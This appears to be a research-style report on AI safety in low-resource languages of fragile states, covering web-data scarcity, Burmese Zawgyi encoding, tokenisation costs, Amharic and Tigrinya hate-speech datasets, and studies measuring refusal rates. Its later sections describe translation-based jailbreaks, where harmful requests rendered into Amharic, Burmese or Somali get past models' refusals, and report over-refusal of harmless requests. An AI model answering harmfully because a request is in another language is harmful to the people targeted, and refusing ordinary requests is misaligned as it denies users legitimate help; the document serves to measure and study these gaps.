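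The word counts understate the amount of Burmese text. The software counted anything between two spaces as a word, and Burmese doesn't regularly put spaces between words, so its "words" average 13 characters against six in English. The character counts understate the amount of Amharic and Tigrinya text, because their script usually writes a consonant and its vowel as one character. Counting documents avoids both problems, although documents vary in length. The collection has about 3,200 English documents for every Burmese one, 15,000 for every Amharic one and 68,000 for every Tigrinya one, compared with 44 for every Vietnamese one.

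Burchell and colleagues list sentence pairs for 50 languages, from Sinhala with 273,000 to Finnish with 29 million, but not for Burmese, Amharic or Tigrinya. Other projects have translated text in these three languages. The gap still matters for safety, because developers and researchers often translate English tests and training examples, and translation software learns from sentence pairs.

These amounts don't follow the number of speakers. Icelandic has fewer than half a million speakers but 1.5 billion words in the collection, almost eight times as many as Amharic. Among the languages of fragile states, Somali has 389 million words, Hausa 153 million and Oromo 29 million, although Oromo has more speakers than Somali.

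Newer collections are larger but no more balanced. *HPLT 3.0* (2025), the successor to this collection, has about 16 trillion English tokens (the pieces into which a model cuts text), up from 3.9 trillion in the previous version. All other languages together grew from 7.2 trillion to 13 trillion, so their share fell from 65% to 45%. In Common Crawl, Amharic accounted for 0.0046% of pages in a 2026 crawl, according to Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated analysis of the archive's statistics. Aziz and colleagues call a language low-resource if its share is below 0.1%, which is about twenty times Amharic's share.

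### Why so little of it reaches a dataset

The web archives that language models learn from contain only a small part of what people in these countries write. In Myanmar, much of that writing is on Facebook. Web crawlers collect open web pages, so they miss private messages and most of what people post on a platform that requires a login.

The open web in a smaller language can also consist mostly of a few kinds of site. Burchell and colleagues found that 48% of the Tigrinya documents came from news and media outlets, while for several other African languages more than 90% came from religious sites. News is a better source than scripture for learning how people discuss a war, but it contains little of the slang, insults and casual advice that people type into a chat window. Relying on a few outlets is also risky because the supply of text shrinks if one closes.

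Some text gets lost or mislabelled during processing. Dataset builders use software to identify each page's language, remove duplicates and discard low-quality pages. For many of these steps, *FineWeb2* (2025), another large multilingual collection, relies on software that splits text into words. This is easy in English but harder in Burmese, where errors could affect which pages are kept.

Amharic and Tigrinya share the Ge'ez script, so the letters alone don't identify the language. To build the first dataset of Amharic tweets for studying abuse, Yimam, Ayele and Biemann had to compare tweets with existing Amharic, Tigrinya and Ge'ez texts and keep only the Amharic ones (*Analysis of the Ethiopic Twitter Dataset for Abusive Speech in Amharic*, 2019).

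Few people check the result. For *HPLT 3.0*, native or fluent speakers inspected samples in 23 languages, chosen partly by which speakers were available. They found that most of the documents labelled Bosnian were in Serbian. They did not inspect Burmese, Amharic or Tigrinya, and Yoruba was the only sub-Saharan African language they covered. Confusion between Amharic and Tigrinya could therefore go unnoticed, so the Tigrinya total, though precise, may be less reliable than it looks.

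### One Burmese word, two codes

Burmese has an extra problem, because for years most people in Myanmar typed it in a font called Zawgyi, which produced text that international software couldn't read. Computers store text as numbers called code points, and a font turns the numbers into shapes on the screen. Unicode is the international standard that assigns the numbers. Zawgyi dates from the 2000s, when few devices supported Burmese in Unicode, and it uses many of the same numbers for different shapes.

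The documentation for ricelang, a software toolkit for Burmese, gives the sentence ထမင်းစားပြီးပြီလား ("Have you eaten?") in both systems. Each version has 18 code points and looks normal in its own font, but the two differ in five positions. The table shows the differences in one syllable, ပြီး ("finish").

| Position | Unicode | Zawgyi |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | U+1015, the letter *pa* | U+107F, a mark that curls around the next letter |
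| 2 | U+103C, the mark that curls around *pa* | U+1015, the letter *pa* |
| 3 | U+102E, a vowel | U+102E, the same vowel |
| 4 | U+1038, a tone mark | U+1038, the same tone mark |

In the Burmese word for "finish", Unicode stores the letter *pa* before the curling mark because speakers pronounce *pa* first, while Zawgyi stores the mark first because it begins further left on the page. Zawgyi also uses a different number for the mark, U+107F, which Unicode assigns to a letter of Shan, another language of Myanmar. Software that expects Unicode therefore reads the Zawgyi word as a Shan letter followed by *pa*.

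A classifier processes the numeric codes for characters, not their shapes on the screen. Zawgyi and Unicode encode many Burmese words differently, so a classifier trained only on one has trouble with the other. Some words have the same codes in both, including စား ("eat") and the slur "kalar". A keyword filter can therefore find "kalar" in either system, but a classifier that needs the rest of the sentence to distinguish an insult from a comment about the word may fail. This partial failure is hard to spot because the classifier still catches some posts.

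Software can convert text between the two systems fairly easily once it knows which one the text uses, but this is hard to detect because the same code points can form plausible text in both. Meta's *Integrating autoconversion* describes how engineers trained a model on text in both systems to estimate how likely each sequence of code points is in Zawgyi and in Unicode. They used Facebook posts for training because these are shorter and less formal than most web pages and contain more slang and abbreviations. When someone opens a post, the server compares the post's system with that of the reader's device and converts the text if they differ. Meta also worried that Zawgyi text would make it harder to detect posts that broke its rules.

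Detectors with hand-written rules can mistake text in smaller languages such as Shan and Mon for Zawgyi, according to the documentation for Myanmar Tools, a free library that Google and Facebook use. This happens because Zawgyi reuses code points that Unicode assigns to those languages, such as U+107F, which is a Shan letter in Unicode. If the software then converts a Shan post, it scrambles text that was already correct.

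Myanmar has mostly moved to Unicode since 2019, according to the toolkit's documentation, though some older Zawgyi content remains. Global Voices' *Unified under one font system as Myanmar prepares to migrate* (2019) reported that all government ministries had switched by April 2019, ahead of a national changeover that October.

That older content matters for training because most of the archived pages that Burchell and colleagues used date from before the end of 2020, and many Burmese pages from those years were probably in Zawgyi. Much of the hate speech against the Rohingya from 2012 to 2018 also dates from the Zawgyi period, and anyone training a classifier on it needs to convert it first. In Frontier Myanmar's *Zawgyi to Unicode*, Ye Myat Thu asked what companies such as Facebook and Google would do with their old Zawgyi data.

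### Cutting sentences into tokens

Even text in correct Unicode can take a lot of computation for a model to process. A tokeniser cuts text into tokens by matching it against a fixed list of pieces, which has about 256,000 entries for Google's Gemma 3 models. Developers usually build this list from the sequences that occur most often in a sample of text, so common English words get their own pieces, while words in a language with little text have to be assembled from shorter ones. If a character is not on the list, many tokenisers split it into bytes, the units in which computers store text. In the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte and a Burmese or Ge'ez character takes three.

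The table shows one question in three languages. The last three columns are calculated limits, and a real model's count depends on its tokeniser.

| Language | Sentence | Tokens if every word has a piece | Tokens if every character has a piece | Tokens if only bytes match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Have you eaten? | 4 | 15 | 15 |
| Burmese | ထမင်းစားပြီးပြီလား | fewer than 18 | 18 | 54 |
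| Amharic | በልተሃል? | 2 | 6 | 16 |

English is nearly always in the first of these situations. A tokeniser that has tokens for individual Burmese characters, but not for longer pieces of Burmese text, needs 18 tokens where English needs four, or 4.5 times as many. If it has to use bytes, it needs more than 13 times as many as English. Amharic needs 1.5 times as many tokens as English for characters and four times as many for bytes. It needs fewer than Burmese because each Amharic character represents a syllable and this whole question is one word, whereas Burmese writes many vowels, tones and other marks as separate characters.

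Companies generally charge developers by the token, so an advice line that uses 4.5 times as many tokens in Burmese as in English would cost 4.5 times as much for the same conversation. A model can also read only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. A 100,000-token window would hold about as much text in Burmese as a 22,000-token window would in English, so instructions and earlier messages would fill it sooner.

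Splitting text into bytes also makes Burmese harder for a model to learn. Each character takes three bytes, and a single byte means nothing by itself, so the model has to learn to combine several tokens before it can recognise a syllable, and it has far fewer examples to learn from than in English. When a tokeniser splits a language into such small pieces, the language also makes up a larger share of a collection's tokens without having any more text.

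### Labelled hate speech

Labelled examples are less scarce in Amharic than in Tigrinya because Ethiopian researchers have studied abusive language in Amharic for years. *EthioLLM* (2024) combined data from earlier studies into a collection of about 52,000 Amharic entries for hate-speech detection, and used 12,800 for Oromo. Combining datasets provides more examples, but researchers don't share a definition of hate speech, so two studies may label the same sentence differently.

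*AfriHate* applies one set of labels to tweets in 15 African languages. Its team collected tweets from 2012 to 2023 and asked native speakers to mark each as hateful, abusive or neutral. For hateful tweets, the annotators also marked whether the target group was defined by ethnicity, politics, religion, gender, disability or something else.

| | Amharic | Tigrinya |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 2,246 | 2,940 |
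| Abusive | 1,353 | 1,070 |
| Neutral | 1,359 | 1,062 |
| Total | 4,958 | 5,072 |
| Annotators | 11 | 8 |
| Agreement (kappa) | 0.63 | 0.46 |

Finding annotators took more work than it would have in English. Researchers often hire annotators through crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, but these had no suitable ones for African languages. So the team recruited and trained native speakers itself, paid them more than the minimum wage, and appointed a native speaker of each language to check quality. Because the material was distressing, annotators could stop at any time. Four people labelled each Amharic and Tigrinya tweet, and at least three had to agree on the final label.

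Kappa measures how much more often annotators agree than they would by choosing at random. For the version that the *AfriHate* team used,

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where P is the share of pairs of annotators who agree and k is the number of labels. With three labels, a kappa of 0.63 means that two annotators gave an Amharic tweet the same label about 75% of the time. For Tigrinya the figure is about 64%, and Somali had the same low score. The highest scores, 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and Zulu, aren't quite comparable, because in those languages the team first picked out tweets that were likely to be abusive, which may have made the labelling easier.

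More than half of the Tigrinya tweets are hateful, but this does not reflect how Tigrinya speakers usually write, because the team searched for tweets using lists of hateful, abusive and controversial words. The words came from native speakers, the followers of social media influencers and existing lexicons. This is a sensible way to find rare material, but it favours insults that somebody already knew to list. The dataset also contains no Tigrinya tweets labelled as hate based on gender or disability, and only 15 Amharic ones for gender, so a classifier trained on it would have almost no examples of attacks on women to learn from. The team advises against using models trained on the data to remove posts automatically.

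*AfriHate* doesn't cover Burmese. The largest store of labelled Burmese data is probably inside Meta, where each decision to remove a post or leave it up is a kind of label. Facebook reported 64,000 removals in Myanmar for one quarter of 2018, about three times the number of items *AfriHate* has for Swahili, its largest language. Many of Meta's decisions may have been wrong, but outside researchers can't see the data, so they can't use or correct it.

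### Examples of good refusals

Safety training examples are probably the scarcest kind of data, but companies rarely publish the data behind their assistants, so outsiders can't count how many Burmese or Tigrinya refusals a commercial model was trained on. Lemofouet and colleagues name the shortage of preference data (comparisons between better and worse replies) in local languages as one cause of poor safety. The projects they review suggest how much would be reasonable. One translated preference data into Hindi and found that 40,000 carefully filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. Even the smaller figure is about eight times the number of Tigrinya tweets in *AfriHate*.

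Safety training examples are harder to collect than web text because people don't produce them in everyday life. Somebody has to write a plausible harmful request, a harmless one that sounds similar, and good replies to both. A translator can convert an English set, but Lemofouet and colleagues note that translation may lose the harmful intent. If a request becomes harmless in Amharic but the translated reply still refuses it, the pair teaches a model to over-refuse. A model can also write the examples, but one trained on too little Tigrinya text will write poor refusals in Tigrinya.

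### What war does to the data

War makes each of these tasks harder, and it can stop people from posting at all. Most of Tigray had no internet access during the two-year war there, so the Tigrinya tweets in *AfriHate* from that period probably came largely from Eritreans, emigrants and others outside the region. They may have used the same insults as people in Tigray, but they had less reason to post about food, medicine or soldiers in their own street. In Myanmar, the army blocked Facebook after seizing power in February 2021, which made ordinary posting harder and riskier.

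Labelling can be dangerous too. Someone who labels nationalist posts as hate speech for a foreign university could be called a traitor, like the human rights defender in Myanmar whom Facebook users accused of helping UN investigators. The people best able to recognise threats against a minority often belong to it, and they may have fled, may have lost internet access or may have more urgent things to do. About 145,000 of the Rohingya still in Myanmar live in displacement camps in Rakhine State, according to the UK government's *Country policy and information note* (2026).

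Even safe and well-paid annotators may disagree about what they are reading. *AfriHate* includes a Tigrinya tweet whose writer asks whether Tigrayans have no man like Bismarck, who unified Germany. Its final label was ethnic hate, which few outsiders would guess from the words. Another example, an Amharic tweet calling somebody a thief and a renegade, has the milder label of abuse, although calling someone a renegade during a war could amount to naming them as an enemy.

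Politics and ethnicity are also difficult to separate in Ethiopia, where many parties represent a particular ethnic group. Annotators marked politics as the target of 2,251 hateful Tigrinya tweets and ethnicity as the target of 573. One reader might see an attack on Tigray's ruling party as ordinary criticism, while another sees it as an attack on all Tigrayans. The kappa of 0.46 may reflect such divisions, but annotators can also disagree because instructions are vague or a tweet lacks context. A majority vote doesn't resolve these disagreements, and if most annotators come from one side of a conflict, the classifier learns their view. *AfriHate* also provides the individual labels, so other researchers can at least study where annotators disagreed.

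Words can also become insults over time. "Weyane" was the name of a Tigrayan revolt in the 1940s, and the party that later governed Tigray adopted it with pride. The party's opponents came to use it as an insult, sometimes for Tigrayans in general. Meanings also vary by region. *AfriHate*'s annotators found that "aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, which helps explain why a search for Hausa hate speech at first returned mostly neutral tweets.

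A fixed dataset can't keep up with such changes. *AfriHate* stops in 2023 because Twitter, now X, ended the free access that had let researchers collect up to 10 million tweets a month. Insults that appeared later are missing from it. A new war would produce more, and researchers would have to pay for access or find another source when they most needed recent examples.

### Rohingya

All of these problems are worse for Rohingya. It does not appear in the language counts that Burchell and colleagues published. Those counts include two other minority languages of Myanmar, but with only six million words for Kachin and 1.6 million for Shan.

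Hanifi Rohingya, the script designed for the Rohingya language, was added to Unicode only in 2018. People also write Rohingya in two other scripts, and their spelling varies, so the same word can appear as several unrelated sequences of code points. A keyword list or classifier needs examples of each. *FineWeb2* can treat each combination of language and script as a separate category. Dividing Rohingya that way would be accurate but would split one very small collection into three smaller ones.

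The lack of data also perpetuates itself. Developers need software that can recognise a language before they can add it to a web collection, and they need text already identified as that language to train the software. If the software has not been trained on Rohingya, it will discard a Rohingya page or label it as another language, and the next collection will have no more Rohingya than the last. A speaker could break this cycle by gathering and labelling pages by hand, but would have to decide which script and spelling to start with.

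Most of the posts that Reuters found attacking the Rohingya were in Burmese, so protecting them from that abuse depends mainly on Burmese data. The shortage of Rohingya text still matters, because the Rohingya need such data to ask a model for help in their own language, and for a platform to understand their reports of an attack.

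## How often do models refuse harmful requests in these languages?

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong et al., 2023) translated 520 harmful English requests into four low-resource languages and found that GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 79% of them in at least one of those languages. The rate for any single language was at most 53%. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng et al., 2024) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. OpenAI has since replaced those models, and the results of tests published in 2026 range from almost no gap between languages to almost no refusals.

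### Amharic and Burmese

The most detailed figures for languages of fragile states come from Aziz and colleagues, who tested three small open models (Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B) in 23 languages. They used Google Translate to translate the same 572 harmful and 500 harmless English requests into each language. The harmful requests came from public red-teaming collections, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions.

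On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. In low-resource languages, they also refused 9.8% of harmless requests. The table gives the rates for English and for four languages spoken in countries on the World Bank's 2026 list. It includes Persian because Dari, one of Afghanistan's two main languages, is a variety of Persian.

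| Language | Qwen: harmful refused | Qwen: harmless refused | Gemma: harmful refused | Gemma: harmless refused | Llama: harmful refused | Llama: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5% | 0.4% | 97.9% | 2.0% | 92.7% | 0.4% |
| Arabic | 82.5% | 1.0% | 93.5% | 2.8% | 79.7% | 1.8% |
| Persian | 67.0% | 2.0% | 92.3% | 1.6% | 68.0% | 0.8% |
| Burmese | 29.5% | 8.4% | 54.9% | 3.8% | 40.2% | 8.0% |
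| Amharic | 4.4% | 5.4% | 72.7% | 14.4% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

On average, the three models refused harmful requests less often in Amharic (29%) and Burmese (42%) than in any of the other 21 languages. Qwen and Llama refused far less often in Amharic than in Burmese, but Gemma refused more often in Amharic.

Qwen's refusal gap in Amharic is 85 percentage points. It refused about 25 of the 572 harmful requests and 27 of the 500 harmless ones, so it was no more likely to refuse a harmful request than a harmless one. Llama did only slightly better. In Amharic, the replies of two of the three models barely distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, although the low-resource average suggests that models can still tell them apart. Aziz and colleagues could still find a difference between the two kinds of request in the models' internal activations.

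Gemma did distinguish between the two kinds of request in Amharic, but it also refused about one in seven everyday Amharic instructions, compared with one in 50 in English. Someone using Gemma in Amharic would therefore have had weaker protection from harmful answers and more trouble getting ordinary ones.

The amount of text in a language doesn't fully explain these rates. Llama refused only 57.0% of harmful requests in Japanese, a high-resource language, and 50.5% in Korean, which is not far above its rate in Burmese. The true low-resource rates were probably about three percentage points lower, since the judge model counted 146 refusals in a set of 600 replies and human annotators counted 127.

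### Ten widely used models

Small open models from 2024 are a poor guide to the assistants that most people use. In *Global Security Blind Spots*, Migone (2026) tested ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Migone counted unsafe answers rather than failures to refuse, and only for requests that the model had handled safely in English.

To see why that restriction matters, suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 20 of 100 requests in English and to 40 in Somali, including the same 20. Half of the Somali failures are not due to translation, because the model also fails on those requests in English. Of the 80 requests it answers safely in English, it answers 20 unsafely in Somali. The failure rate due to translation is therefore 25%, compared with a raw Somali rate of 40%.

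The models' mean failure rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. A failure was an unsafe answer to a translated request that the model had handled safely in English.

Ranking the models by these rates is unreliable because there are several reasonable ways to account for safety in English, and the choice can reverse the order. One way is to score each model on the requests that it handled safely in English. Another is to score all the models on only the requests that every model handled safely in English. In the invented example below, model B handled 50 of 100 requests safely in English, and model A handled the same 50 and another 40.

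| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests safe in English | 90 | 50 |
| Of these, unsafe after translation | 27 (30%) | 14 (28%) |
| Requests safe in English for both models | 50 | 50 |
| Of these, unsafe after translation | 10 (20%) | 14 (28%) |

Model B looks slightly safer when each model has its own list, because B's list leaves out the harder requests that it had failed in English. On the shared list, model A is clearly safer. Migone compared three methods that should estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the method, even though the replies were the same. The study is therefore good evidence that widely used models have a gap, but poor evidence about which is safest.

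The failures were concentrated in broadly the same language families for all the models. Welo Data (2026), a data vendor that promoted an earlier version of the research, reported in a press release that unsafe answers increased most in Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan languages. Makhuwa, spoken in Mozambique, is a Niger-Congo language, and Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, is a Nilo-Saharan one. Amharic, Tigrinya, Oromo, Somali and Hausa belong to neither family.

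Bad translation could produce the same pattern. If translation software garbles Dinka more than other languages, every model will behave oddly in Dinka, whatever its safety training. Migone could not separate this effect from the ordering of language families that the models shared. But the ordering also differed between models, and those differences remained after every control, which garbled prompts alone would not easily explain.

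### Hausa, Somali and Nigerian Pidgin

For a small test in *LSR*, Faruna (2026) sent 14 harmful requests in each of four West African languages, along with English counterparts, to Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model refused about 90% of the requests in English, 40% in Hausa, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers.

With 14 requests, each one changes the refusal rate by about seven percentage points. Six refusals out of 14 would be 43%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 67%. The Hausa rate is therefore a rough estimate, and the study can't show that Hausa is worse than Yoruba or Igbo. The difference from English is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

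A bigger problem than chance is that the English requests were blunt, while many of those in the African languages had a cultural or historical framing, such as a folk tale or a period drama. Part of the gap may therefore come from the framing. Faruna argues that language matters more, but settling the question would require testing English requests with the same framing.

The test counted a reply as a refusal if it contained an English phrase such as "I can't" or was under 20 words long. It would therefore have counted any long refusal Gemini wrote in Hausa as compliance, making the Hausa refusal rate too low. It would also have counted a short harmful answer as a refusal.

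*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, a 2026 case study of Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, found that Google's slightly older Gemini 2.0 Flash was about as safe in both languages as in English. The Pidgin result is less surprising because Pidgin takes much of its vocabulary from English. The two studies disagree about Yoruba, and their different model versions, prompts and ways of counting could each be responsible.

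The Somali results are more consistent with the Amharic ones. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), four small open models refused 83% to 100% of 100 harmful requests in English, but only 5% to 60% in Somali. Llama-3.1-8B refused all 100 in English and seven in Somali, close to its 9.8% refusal rate in Amharic. Gemma-2-9B again refused most often.

### Newer and larger models

Some newer open models do much better. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested several of them in 60 languages, starting from 200 harmful requests in English. A well-trained model may refuse to translate such requests, so the researchers had a model replace the harmful words in each request with labelled blanks, translate the rest, and fill the blanks in the new language. They also filled the same blanks with harmless words to create a matching set of requests that a model should answer.

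The table shows the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, and the share of harmless ones that the models refused.

| Model | Unsafe answers, original English | Unsafe answers, translated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
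| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

Qwen3.5-27B gave almost no unsafe answers in any condition and seldom refused harmless requests, a great improvement on the Qwen model that hardly ever refused in Amharic. The newer model is also about four times as large, so the comparison can't separate the effects of age and size. Size alone doesn't prevent unsafe answers. Apertus-70B, from a Swiss research initiative, is one of the two largest models in the table but has the second-highest rate of unsafe answers after translation.

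English results were most misleading for Olmo, which gave no unsafe answers to the English requests but had a failure rate of 13.7% in the other languages. Llama-3.3-70B, by contrast, was more than twice as likely to give an unsafe answer in English as in translation.

These averages probably hide worse results in some languages. The 60 languages include well-resourced ones, and a model that failed often in five languages and hardly ever in the rest would still have a low average. A low rate of unsafe answers also does not mean a model is useful. GPT-OSS-20B, the model that recommended toxic products in Hausa, refused almost a third of the harmless requests.

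The measured over-refusal rates are probably overestimates for all the models. Fluent speakers who checked a sample agreed with the researchers' "harmless" label only 65% of the time. They often disagreed because a softened request still sounded dangerous, so some of the refusals counted as over-refusals were reasonable.

The best commercial models may have closed the gap between English and other languages with plenty of text. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety test in English and three other languages, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored the maximum of 1.00 both in English and overall. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall. English made up a quarter of the test, so Gemini averaged about 0.49 in the other three languages. This agrees with Faruna's finding that Gemini 2.5 Flash was less safe outside English. However, three languages are too few to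 show how GPT-5.5 or Claude would behave in Somali or Burmese.

A few commercial models are safer outside English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports that GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict, whereas attacks on xAI's Grok succeeded 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The researchers also examined 300 replies from models that were least safe in English, and found detailed compliance in English and short, clear refusals in the other languages. This suggests that poor comprehension doesn't explain the difference. Developers therefore can't assume that a model is safer in English or in another language without testing it.

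No public test seems to measure how often the companies' newest flagship models refuse harmful requests in Burmese, Amharic, Somali or Hausa. *AfriGuard* has scores for some newer models in African languages, but mainly covers detection. Migone's results come closest to such a test for widely used assistants, and they suggest it would be unwise to assume that the perfect scores in *AIR-BENCH Live* hold in languages it didn't cover.

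### What counts as a failure

Two tests of the same model in the same language can give very different rates. Aziz and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 38.6% of harmful requests in Swahili, so it failed to refuse about 61%. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found that the same model gave unsafe answers to only eight of 75 Swahili requests (10.7%) and to none of the same requests in English.

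Much of the difference between the 61% and 11% failure rates probably comes from how the tests define failure, because unusable output counts as a failure in the first but not in the second. The requests also differed, so subtracting one rate from the other would not give the share of unusable output.

The choice of requests affects both kinds of error, refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones. Qwen2.5-7B refused just 0.4% of Alpaca's everyday instructions in English, which are easy to recognise as harmless. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that the model refused 6.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest, which is designed to bring out over-refusal. That rate rose to between 13.0% and 23.7% in 11 other languages, while the model's refusal of harmful requests stayed largely stable. Llama-3.1-8B changed mainly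 in how often it refused harmful requests, from 97.5% in English to 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish.

These results are much better than the same models' rates in Amharic, partly because Turkish and Bengali have more text for a model to learn from. The harm from weak language coverage can also take different forms. A Bengali speaker using Qwen would mostly have noticed unnecessary refusals, whereas Llama became more likely to help with harmful requests.

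Some test builders deliberately keep only difficult requests. *TukaBench* removed the contributor-written requests that GPT-5.2 trivially refused. This helps find weaknesses that remain in good models, but it lowers the refusal rate of any model that would also have refused the removed requests. A lower refusal rate in Amharic or Hausa on *TukaBench* than on an ordinary list therefore does not show that models have become worse.

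Small changes in wording also affect whether models refuse. Neuwinger and colleagues filled the blanks in each template with several different sets of words, and found that models often failed with some sets and not others. Testing only one set would have missed roughly half the templates on which a model could fail. The required reply format can also have an effect. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study of 12 Indian languages in which asking for replies in JSON, a structured data format, increased refusals without stopping harmful requests from succeeding.

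### How translation changes the rates

Errors in machine translation can raise or lower a measured refusal rate. If the software drops the harmful part of a request, a model may give a sensible, harmless answer, which a test that counts only refusals will record as a failure. If the software turns an ordinary word into an alarming one, the model may refuse a request that was harmless in English.

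Aziz and colleagues checked for mistranslation by translating the requests back into English and scoring how closely their meaning matched the originals, on a scale from 0 to 100. The harmful requests scored 92.1 in Amharic and 91.8 in Burmese, compared with 95.2 in German. Since the loss of meaning appears small, mistranslation is unlikely to explain the fall in the refusal rate from 89.5% to 4.4%. But the check doesn't show whether the Amharic sounds natural, because machine translation into Amharic and back can produce normal English even when no Amharic speaker would write the sentence in between.

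The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compared Google Translate and Meta's NLLB and found that translation quality generally improved with the amount of web text in a language. Safety tests therefore tend to be translated worst into the languages with the least text, where they are most needed. A low refusal rate in one of these languages may reflect weak safety training or a bad translation, and only a fluent speaker can tell which.

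### Tigrinya, Pashto, Dari and Dinka

There seems to be no published refusal test devoted to Tigrinya, Pashto, Dari or Dinka. The studies by Migone and by Neuwinger and colleagues cover so many languages that they may include some of these, but an average across languages can't be used as the refusal rate for any one of them.

Persian and Dari are similar in writing, so results in Persian are a reasonable guide to Dari. The three small models refused between 67% and 92% of harmful requests in Persian, so their safeguards would probably work better in Dari than in Amharic or Burmese. This estimate doesn't account for vocabulary and names particular to Afghanistan. Pashto is related to Persian but is a separate language, so results in Persian are a poor guide to Pashto.

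Refusal rates in Amharic, which is related to Tigrinya and uses the same script, are only a rough guide to refusal rates in Tigrinya. The Amharic rates range from 4.4% to 72.7% depending on the model, and the web collection that Burchell and colleagues describe has less than a quarter as many documents in Tigrinya as in Amharic. For Dinka, even a rough comparison is unavailable, because none of the languages with a separate refusal rate is closely related to it.

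## When a model does not refuse, is its answer harmful?

Aziz and colleagues found that models refused harmful requests half as often in poorly resourced languages as in well-resourced ones. This doesn't show how many dangerous answers the models gave, because a model that doesn't refuse can either comply harmfully or produce unusable output. Steering the user towards something safe counts as a refusal.

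A refusal rate doesn't distinguish harmful compliance from unusable output. If the rate falls by 50 percentage points, harmful compliance may have risen by 50 points or not at all. To find out, a person who knows the language, or a program that can evaluate text in it, has to check the replies that aren't refusals.

A low rate of harmful answers is just as ambiguous. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) used software to re-examine four small models' answers in Chinese and Hindi, 200 in total, that a judge model had labelled as not harmful. Only 40% were genuine refusals. In about half, the model had declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* gives the example of Llama-3.1-8B, which reproduces English song lyrics on request, a possible breach of copyright, but doesn't do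 so in Yoruba because it can't write fluent Yoruba lyrics.

### An example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical example, a tester sends a model 100 harmful requests in English. The model refuses 90 and answers 10. When the tester sends the same requests in another language, the model refuses 20, answers 25 and gives garbled replies to 55.

Refusal gap = 90/100 − 20/100 = 0.70

Harmful compliance rate = 25/100 = 0.25

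Harmful answers rose from 10 to 25, a smaller increase than the refusal gap suggests. The other 55 lost refusals became garbled replies that are useless to anyone.

Suppose the developer releases a version that writes the language fluently. The 20 refusals and 25 harmful answers stay the same, and the 55 garbled replies become clear. Whether those become refusals or harmful answers depends on how well the safety training works in that language.

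| What happens to the 55 garbled replies | Refusals | Harmful answers | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All become refusals | 75 | 25 | 0.15 |
| The model refuses 90% of them, as in English | about 70 | about 30 | about 0.2 |
| The model refuses 20 out of every 45, as in its clear replies before | about 44 | about 56 | about 0.46 |
| All become harmful answers | 20 | 80 | 0.70 |

In the last row, harmful answers more than triple while the refusal gap stays at 0.70. In the first row, the gap almost closes, but the model gives the same number of harmful answers as before. A developer who tracked only the refusal gap would miss the increase in harmful answers in the last row and overstate the progress in the first. Garbled replies protect potential victims only until the model learns the language.

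### Somali

In *SomaliBench Eval*, Khalid Yusuf Dahir, an independent researcher and native Somali speaker, tested four open models on 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. The English requests came from two public collections and covered topics such as privacy, hate speech and weapons. Dahir checked the Somali translations. Each model received every request once in each language, along with an English instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. A judge model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, then labelled nearly all of the 800 replies as refused, complied or unclear.

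| Model | English: refused | English: complied | Somali: refused | Somali: complied | Somali: unclear | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 0 | 7 | 12 | 81 | 0.93 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 17 | 5 | 4 | 91 | 0.78 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 4 | 25 | 4 | 71 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 0 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 0.40 |

Across the four models, refusals fell from 379 in English to 97 in Somali, but harmful compliance rose only from 21 to 30. The other 273 Somali replies were unclear, while no English replies were. Unclear replies were the large majority in three of the four models. Aya, a multilingual model from Cohere, complied less often in Somali than in English despite its refusal gap of 0.78.

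Even the count of 30 compliant replies overstates the danger. Dahir found that only nine were coherent passages of Somali. The rest were short assertions, technical text that mixed languages, or broken and repetitive Somali. All nine came from Gemma, the only one of the four models that could write fluent harmful text in Somali. Gemma also had the smallest refusal gap and was the best of the four at refusing in Somali.

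The clear replies hint at what might happen if the other models improved. Gemma and Qwen each refused about 86% of the requests they replied to clearly, while Llama refused only seven of 19. Nineteen replies are too few for a forecast, and the requests that Llama replied to clearly may not be typical of the rest.

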